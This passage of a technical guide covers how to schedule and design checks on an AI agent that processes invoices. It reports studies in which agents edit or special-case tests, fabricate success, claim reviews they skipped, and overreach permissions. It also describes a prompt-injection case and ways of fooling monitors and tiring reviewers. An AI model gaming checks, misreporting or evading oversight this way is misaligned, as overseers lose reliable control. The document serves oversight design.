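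Zhao and colleagues offer a partial solution to both problems. If the chance of an error at each step stays between two limits, regardless of what happened earlier in the run and after every rollback, the expected cost lies between the formula's results for those limits. With an error rate between 0.5 and 2 per cent, a block of 20 would cost between 1.38 and 1.87 per invoice. The case of the withdrawn price list does not meet even this weaker condition, because the error rate on the second attempt is 100 per cent.

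### When a person does the checking

A person who finds a mistake usually looks for where it began, which changes the calculation. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They mostly followed the same cycle:

1. Confirm whether the result looks right.
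2. Diagnose the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until the first wrong one.
3. Correct the agent by telling it what to do differently.
4. Have the agent redo the work from that step.

The steps before the first error survive, so a failed check wastes less than a whole block. Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a method for scheduling checks. Let V(i) be the least expected time needed to finish the task once somebody has confirmed everything up to step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

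T(i, j) = confirm + P(steps i+1 to j are right) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose steps i+1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + V(m−1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible j. There is always a check at the end, so a program can start there and work backwards, reusing each answer as it goes. This technique is called dynamic programming. Each step can have its own success rate and timings, which the simple formula does not allow.

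In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each cost one unit per step. Once step 1 has passed, the published schedule puts checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. In a longer simulation of 16 steps, the program placed more checks around a cluster of four unreliable steps. It scheduled a single check at the end when every step was 99 per cent reliable, and checked nearly every step when reliability was 70 per cent or below.

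In that simulation, confirming took as much effort as redoing one step. With that effort and 99 per cent reliability, the simple formula would put checks nine or ten steps apart. Zhou and colleagues' method allows longer gaps because it finds the first error, so the work before that error can be kept. The invoice agent can also go longer between checks if the check identifies which entry is wrong. One invoice rarely depends on another, so the agent might need to redo only that one.

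#### The study of 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise an agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81 per cent) preferred them.

| Position of the error | Change in time with scheduled checks |
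|---|---|
| Early | about −29% |
| Middle | about −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |

The agent was a simulation with fixed timings and planted errors. Both trials in each compared pair contained an error, so the saving applies to runs that go wrong. In a flawless run, extra checks only add time. The agent was only 87.5 to 93 per cent reliable per step, and the case for intermediate checks weakens as agents improve.

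How difficult a task seemed to participants was a poor guide to how much checking it needed. Many thought shopping was trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. A finance manager could make the same mistake about routine invoices, which is a reason to base the interval between checks on measured error rates.

### Fixed intervals or triggered checks

Checks can also run after particular events instead of after a set number of steps. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, with agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small model does the work while two smaller classifiers read its recent reasoning and actions. One classifier looks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated clicks, and hands control to a larger model. The other looks for milestones, where the agent has completed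 a meaningful part of the task. At each milestone, a larger model checks the work since the last one and takes over if the agent has drifted from the goal.

They compared this with a larger-model check every three, five or seven steps, and reported whichever interval did best.

| Benchmark | Method | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | Triggered | 58.2% | $0.05 |
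| OSWorld | Fixed interval | 55.1% | $0.07 |
| WebArena (websites) | Triggered | 58.8% | $0.21 |
| WebArena | Fixed interval | 52.5% | $0.24 |

The triggered checks did better on both measures. Wei and colleagues suggest that the gap in success was wider on WebArena because its tasks took only about ten steps, so a fixed check could easily come too early or too late. But the fixed-interval version ran without the classifier that detects a stuck agent, so some of the advantage may come from the classifier, and the experiment cannot show how much.

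Triggered checks happen only when the trigger is detected, a weakness that the averages don't show. The milestone classifier found only 64.9 per cent of milestones, and no check takes place at the ones it misses. Checks on a fixed schedule don't depend on detection. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* similarly points out that when agents request their own rollbacks, a scheduled review can detect a lack of progress that the agent has not recognised.

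The invoice company can combine the two by using events only to bring checks forward. The harness would check after ten invoices at the latest, and sooner if it refuses a tool call, if one invoice takes 15 calls instead of the usual five, or if the agent puts three invoices in a row on the exceptions list. The company doesn't need a classifier to find milestones, because the harness can detect when an invoice has both a ledger entry and a payment line.

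### The check before an irreversible commit

Suppose the agent improves until it gets 99.99 per cent of invoices right. With c = 5, the formula now puts checks 221 invoices apart, which is more than the agent processes in a night. A company that followed the formula would send the payment batch to the bank unchecked.

The formula gives this answer because it treats the work of redoing a block as the only loss from a failure. Once the bank has made a wrong payment, the company cannot redo the block and loses the money. Even so, average losses might not justify a check. If errors are independent, the chance of a wrong payment in the batch is about 2 per cent. At €1,000 per payment, the expected loss is only €20 a night, and a careful check by a clerk could cost more.

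But the most expensive errors are unlikely to be independent. A fault in the software that looks up suppliers' accounts could misdirect all 200 payments at once, and a fraudster will look for the kind of invoice the agent gets wrong. A success rate measured on ordinary nights is a poor guide to either case. The company should therefore require a check before every irreversible commit, whatever the estimate of p. Zhou and colleagues, whose method also counts only time, suggest that future work explore compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimated accuracy.

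This rule makes staging more valuable. If the agent paid each invoice as it went, it would need 200 compulsory checks a night, at the 6.06 per invoice in the first table. Holding the payments in one batch reduces this to one compulsory check. One block check can also cover several of the queued emails to suppliers.

The final check has to finish before the books close at 8 a.m. It should cover the whole batch, including the blocks that have already passed, because a payment and its duplicate may be in different blocks. If the check fails or runs out of time, the batch is not released and the suppliers wait another day.

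## What each check should look at

A well-timed check can still pass a bad block if it examines the wrong things. If the harness only asks the agent whether the last 20 invoices are correct, the agent will probably repeat the misreading that caused the mistake. Studies of failed runs are a better guide to what a check should examine, because they show where errors began and what could have exposed them.

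### How 95 runs failed

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Most of the tasks were research questions. Claude, Anthropic's model, read each log in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and what the agents did about it.

In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, errors came early, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run, and took a median of another 67 per cent of the run to show in the result. In 42 per cent of all 95 runs, the failure began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26 per cent it began with a fabrication. Some agents, for example, passed an invented file path or the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which then reported success.

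In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

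An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs. The agents usually responded by retrying or making a new plan, but no response removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

A small model in the paper illustrates why removing errors matters. At each step, a clean run has a 0.03 probability of picking up an error, while a run with an error has a 0.05 probability of failing for good and a probability *r* of removing the error. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if *r* is 0, compared with about six in ten if *r* is 0.25. These probabilities are invented, but an alarm that leaves the wrong ledger entry in place does not raise *r*.

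### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each run, Claude also judged which controls would have detected the error and covered the part of the system it affected, then picked the most direct one.

| Control | Would have reached the error, of 95 runs | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 70 | 11 |
| Task and its limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Comparing beliefs with the environment | 41 | 17 |
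| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules on actions | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Keeping untrusted data apart from instructions | 4 | 1 |
| Restore points | 1 | 0 |

Restore points come last because they cannot detect errors. Restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, provided somebody had noticed the error. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A check therefore has to identify the kind of fault, because that determines whether a rollback will help.

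Nobody tested these controls. Claude estimated from the logs what each would catch, and a language model may overrate what a model judge would detect. Wang and colleagues had no human annotations of their own to compare with Claude's, although its choice of the first error was within one step of existing human labels in 59 per cent of the 88 runs. In 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the results provide little evidence about payments or emails. The low figure for tests may also reflect the tasks, since a research question, unlike an invoice that can be recalculated, rarely comes with a program that can check the answer.

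### The same pattern in coding agents

Every run in that sample failed, so it cannot show whether successful agents pay more attention to evidence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,184 failed runs of coding agents with 610 successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the logs and made the final decisions. The agents used seven models available in 2025, so current models would probably fail less often on the same tasks.

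Here too, errors began early. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and its decisive error came at step 7. Half of the failed runs were past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder and the command failed without an error message. The agent carried on as if it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The mistake became apparent at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project. Listing the current folder at step 3 would have revealed it.

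Failed and successful runs received error signals at almost the same rate, 72 and 74 per cent, but successful agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for failed agents. Some of that gap could come from easier tasks giving clearer signals. Seventy-one per cent of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so a mistake alone is not a reason to end a run.

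Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a separate model could catch failing runs as they happened. It read the opening steps of 600 runs and judged whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. It caught 18.2 per cent of the cases when given only the name of the task, and 28.8 per cent when also given the core requirements. Detection improved most for agents that had ignored a stated requirement, rising from 3 to 22 per cent. The model's alarms were correct 82 per cent of the time, but it rarely raised one before the run could no longer recover. Reading the agent's log is therefore a poor substitute for examining the work.

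### What a check needs

A check first needs the task as originally agreed. In a fifth of the runs from CaptainAgent, one of the systems Wang and colleagues studied, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task. A check against the team's version would have passed an answer that was correct only for that version. The harness should keep the invoice agent's specification in a file the agent cannot edit, and give the checker that file rather than the agent's summary.

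The check should also read the actual state of the environment, because a tool call can succeed without putting the right entry in the ledger. Even a final answer may not come from an agent. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the larger collection, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then printed an answer that no agent had produced. The invoice check should query the ledger and the payment queue directly and match each entry to a logged call.

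Every stored fact needs a source. Wang and colleagues suggest refusing to store any claim without one, a rule that would have blocked most of the fabrications. They also warn that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified" without anyone noticing. If the agent's notes give the price of a chair as €25, they should identify the price list, its version and when the agent read it. A program can then find every entry that relied on a price list that has since been withdrawn.

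Tests can verify anything a program can calculate, provided the agent cannot change the tests. The harness needs a judge for everything else, one that reads the evidence the agent ignored. The harness should collect error messages, empty search results and refused calls from the log and give them to the judge, which might otherwise overlook them as the agent did.

### Passing a test without doing the work

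An agent can satisfy a test and still get the task wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by giving coding agents tests that contradicted the task description. For example, a test might require the answer 3 when the correct answer under the description was 2. The agents were told to follow the description, and to stop and report a faulty test, so any agent that passed had cheated.

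When one wrong expected answer in the tests made a task impossible, GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the tasks on large software projects and 2.9 per cent of the short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equal" so that a wrong value counted as right.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the set-up. Unless the table says otherwise, the rates are for large projects where two tests contradicted each other.

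| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Stopped edits, but not code written to recognise a test |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54 to 9%, o3 from 49 to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 66 to 54%, and from over 90 to 1% on short problems |
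| Allow several attempts with feedback | Average across models rose from 33 to 38% |

These rates do not show how often agents cheat on ordinary work, because an honest agent could not pass these tests. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. That is a commentator's impression, and no measured rate supports it.

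The invoice agent cannot edit the harness's tests, but it could still pass a badly chosen one. Suppose a test compares each ledger entry with the purchase order. An agent that copies the amount from the order will always pass, even when the supplier has billed a different sum. The test also has to compare the entry with the original invoice.

The exceptions list lets the agent honestly report that it can't process an invoice, like the option to ask for a person in ImpossibleBench. The agent can also use the list to avoid difficult invoices, so the check has to cover the exceptions too. After a failed check, the note to the agent should identify the invoice and the broken rule, as in "The quantity on invoice 23 disagrees with the delivery note." It should not include the value that would pass, because the agent could follow a note like "enter 38" without reading either document.

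### Checkers that repeat the agent's mistakes

A second opinion is worth little if it rests on the same evidence. If the agent and the checker both use a withdrawn price list, they will agree on the wrong total. For two checks with misses M₁ and M₂, the chance that an error gets past both is

Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁).

The earlier pair of checks, which each miss 10 per cent of errors, will together miss 1 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but 6 per cent if the second check misses 60 per cent of the errors that the first one missed. The company should therefore measure the second check on errors that the first one missed.

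Three AI monitors that all read the same supplier email should count as one source of evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a payments experiment in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), in which every reliable way of fooling a group of monitors used a source of evidence that they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4 per cent.

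The agent's explanation can also mislead a checker. In ImpossibleBench, Claude monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on large projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to replace outdated setting names, but a faulty test required the program to keep giving an old name priority. The agent satisfied the test and called the result "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this justification. ImpossibleBench did not test a monitor that couldn't read such justifications, but the invoice judge doesn't need them, since it can read the original documents, so they can be withheld.

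Self-review has the same weakness and adds another, because the agent may misreport what it checked. Three further results that Wang and colleagues cite from 2026 give an idea of the rates:

- In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues placed computer-operating agents in 2,250 situations that already contained an error. Even the best result for recognising that something was wrong was 44 per cent.
- Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues found that coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.
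- Kraishan planted faults in agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent.

The last result matters most for invoices, where a wrong amount usually looks like any other amount. Asking the agent to confirm its own success is especially risky late in a failing run. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26 per cent of failed runs, and in 84 per cent of those cases the fabrication began after the run could no longer recover.

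Newer models still produce faulty work and can misjudge it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too small a text budget, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up. The invoice agent could make a similar mistake by reporting eight delivery notes as missing when the document server was down.

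### The check for a block of 20 invoices

The company can now write the check. The harness runs it after the agent finishes a block, and the agent cannot change the block until the check is done. The same steps work for the shorter blocks that suit a new agent.

1. **Fix the version.** The harness computes a digital fingerprint of the 20 results and marks the block as passed only for that fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could alter an entry after the check and before the release.
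2. **Count the invoices.** A program takes the 20 invoice numbers from the document store. Each must appear once, either in the ledger with one payment line or on the exceptions list with a reason.
3. **Recalculate.** The program fetches each invoice, order and delivery note from the original system. It compares the supplier, order number, quantity, price and total with the ledger entry and payment line. It also confirms that debits equal credits, that the account is the one in the supplier's file and that payments against each order, including those from earlier nights, do not exceed its value.
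4. **Trace the sources.** Each entry must refer to the documents and versions behind it. The program confirms that the log shows the agent reading them and that none has since been withdrawn.
5. **Collect the warnings.** The program lists every error, empty result and refused call since the last check. Each one needs a later action that resolved it. For example, a second search that found the order would resolve an empty search result. A promise in the agent's notes to look again would not.
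6. **Repeat the search for exceptions.** For every invoice on the exceptions list, the program searches the open orders by supplier and amount. If it finds a possible match, the invoice fails.
7. **Ask a judge.** A separate model receives the specification, the original documents, the entries and the warnings, but not the agent's explanations. For each invoice, it looks for anything in the documents that contradicts the entry and has to quote the relevant line. If it cannot decide, a clerk looks at the invoice in the morning.

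In the earlier example, a supplier has two open orders for €1,000 each, and the payment rules cannot detect that the agent has charged the wrong one. Step 3 catches the mistake if the delivery note gives the other order number. If the note only describes the goods, the judge in step 7 has to detect that the note lists chairs while the order was for desks.

The judge's task is narrow because models are poor at open-ended diagnosis. Wang and colleagues cite a test by Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) in which the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. Comparing one entry with three documents should be much easier, but the company still has to test how well the judge does it.

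A failed check can lead to three different responses:

| What the check found | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Wrong entries, but a clear task and current sources | Restores the last good state and adds a note on the failed rule |
| A withdrawn or unavailable source | Replaces or reconnects the source first, then restores; otherwise makes a safe stop |
| An unclear specification or a faulty rule | Makes a safe stop, because a retry would repeat the fault |

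In the second case, the harness also has to remove the old price from the agent's context. Otherwise the agent may keep using it, as in the runs where the agent's new plan still relied on the belief that had caused the problem.

The harness should record a result for every test on every invoice and treat a missing result as a failure. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting coverage, the share of required results that were recorded, separately for each type of requirement. If five tests have to run on each of 200 invoices a night, the harness should record 1,000 results. Overall coverage of 98 per cent could still mean that the source test skipped a tenth of the invoices, because all 20 missing results could belong to that test.

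Coverage shows that the tests ran, but not how many errors they miss. When the company plants errors to measure that, it should choose kinds the agent really makes, such as a plausible wrong quantity, a withdrawn price or a good invoice wrongly listed as an exception. Overall accuracy can't replace this measurement, because if the agent gets 99 per cent of invoices right, a judge that approves everything will also be right 99 per cent of the time while missing every error.

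## Who approves risky actions: people, standing rules or a classifier

Checking a block of invoices shows whether the agent's work is correct, but risky actions, such as releasing the payment batch or emailing a supplier, still need approval. Hard limits already block everything the company could rule out, but an action they permit can still be wrong. A person can approve each action, the company can decide in advance by writing standing rules, or a classifier, here a separate model that reads each proposed action, can allow or block it.

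Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, whose users may face dozens of these decisions a day.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code used to ask its users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company compared users' approvals with a classifier's before making the classifier the default approver in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

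| Who blocked the command | Commands, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier | 937 (89.0%) |
| Classifier but not the tester | 800 |
| Tester but not the classifier | 6 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

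Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a wrong approval. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate.

Records of ordinary use also suggest that people stop reading prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 3 per cent of single permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work, so users can more easily see what it would lead to. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't measure how well they notice danger. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

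Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the classifier is now on by default for sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. For the invoice company, the nearest equivalent to such a change is releasing the payment batch.

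### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, in which tools that only read run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because programmers can usually reverse them with version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool results, which may contain planted instructions. But if the agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot check without the tool results whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

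Each decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

| | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed, of 52 cases | 6.6% | 17% |
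| Invented data thefts missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more overreach through. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it.

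When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals. If nobody is available, the harness ends the run, much as the invoice policy does after three refused payments.

### Why an independent test found many more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same classifier on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in a system where other people have jobs with similar names. An answer key lists which items the agent may act on.

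The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the answer key. Claude Code allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent.

The classifier missed some actions because they never reached it. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects. Claude Code treated this as a routine edit inside the project folder. Such edits accounted for 51 of the misses. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the overreach and blocked 31.9 per cent of the legitimate actions.

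The 17 per cent and 81 per cent rates are not directly comparable, as Ji and colleagues say. The 17 per cent comes from overreach that occurred in ordinary work. The 81 per cent comes from AmPermBench, which places permitted and forbidden items side by side and leaves the request vague.

A later study found a more specific reason: the classifiers often weren't given the rule that an action broke. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third programming agent, Qwen Code. The three classifiers missed between 54 and 93 per cent of the overreach. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the tools' output. For instance, one request asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying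 whose, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying which items the agent could change, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Overreach missed, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
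| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none of them attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

Using a stronger model to check actions did not make up for the lack of a clear rule. With the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 under the stronger model, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions with the stronger model, up from 23.

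Showing the classifier what the tools had returned helped only when the request stated the limits. Across ten model settings, the miss rate stayed at about 60 per cent when the request was vague, but fell from 9 to 2 per cent when the limits were stated.

Some errors remained even with a clear rule. In one run, Codex's classifier rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effect was small or reversible. An approver's instructions should therefore state that low risk does not justify approving an action that lacks permission.

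Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were always complete. A real company will leave out some of its rules. This is less of a problem for the invoice agent because its specification already lists the permitted actions and the conditions on every payment, and the harness can give that text to the classifier.

### Standing rules that people write for themselves

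If clear rules help a classifier, setting rules in advance might also help people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

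People in one group approved every action themselves. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
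|---|---|---|---|
| Person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model first, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjustment for differences between the actions, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference from the second group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

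The rules provided little protection because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent proposes an action. When prompted, people in this group approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40.3 per cent among those who were asked about every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

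The first group was in effect asked about everything and blocked more, so choosing "ask" doesn't fully explain the result. People with rules may have approved more often because they felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan did not collect their reasons. People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so asking clerks whether they feel in control would be a poor test of an approval system.

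The people in this study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. They saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A clerk reviewing invoices is closer to the testers' situation because bad payments are rare.

The study was a simulation with no real money at stake, and its four categories were broad. A company can write narrower rules, such as "allow emails only to the address in the supplier's file". Yan similarly suggests that an individual's repeated approvals for the same recipient could become a rule for that recipient alone.

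### Attention as a budget

Every "ask" rule uses some of a person's attention, and the person may have less left for the next prompt. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action falls after a certain number of reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

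Turan applied this to 125 actions by programming agents, 83 of them dangerous. A model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Dangerous actions run without review if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, the reviewer gets so many actions that they become too tired to notice the dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the person reviews everything |
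|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in each case. This modelling result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the direction of the effect, but they blocked only 17 per cent at the start, whereas Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. The table therefore gives a reason to limit the number of reviews, but it can't be used to set the limit.

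The same formula gives a rough estimate for the invoice company. If a clerk with a capacity of 25 approved all 200 payments one by one, and a bad payment was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the clerk would catch it about 38 per cent of the time. If the company sent the clerk only 20 payments, including the bad one, the clerk would always catch it. A bad payment left out of the 20 would get no individual review, so the benefit depends on how well the company selects them.

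Attackers can deliberately use up a reviewer's capacity. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40 per cent of the time. When it sent 26 per cent, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try this on the invoice company by sending dozens of slightly irregular invoices before the fraudulent one.

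### Approving the consequence

An attentive reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the prompt shows only the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the agent may send email and the auditor is an approved recipient. Sending the file would break the user's instruction only because the agent had earlier put the raw rows in it.

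Hossain and colleagues built software that records what the agent derived each file from, as Cordon does, so the agent cannot hide the rows by copying them under a new name. Before the agent takes a risky action, the software classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or, if part of the history is missing, unknown.

The approval screen shows four things:

- the user's restriction in its original words
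- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the log and not from the agent's description
- one sentence on the combined effect, in this case that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor
- links to the logged events that support that sentence

They compared this screen with three simpler ones. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

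| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Rearranging the facts by consequence seemed to help further, by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the sample was small and the 95 per cent interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The new order made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests on either screen. Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a clerk would.

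The software was more effective when it could block actions itself. In tests with two small models under attack, it cut the share of runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one model and from 48.3 to 5.8 per cent for the other, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software decide the clear cases and sending the "unknown" ones to people, with a note on what evidence is missing.

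#### Showing a classifier what a command does

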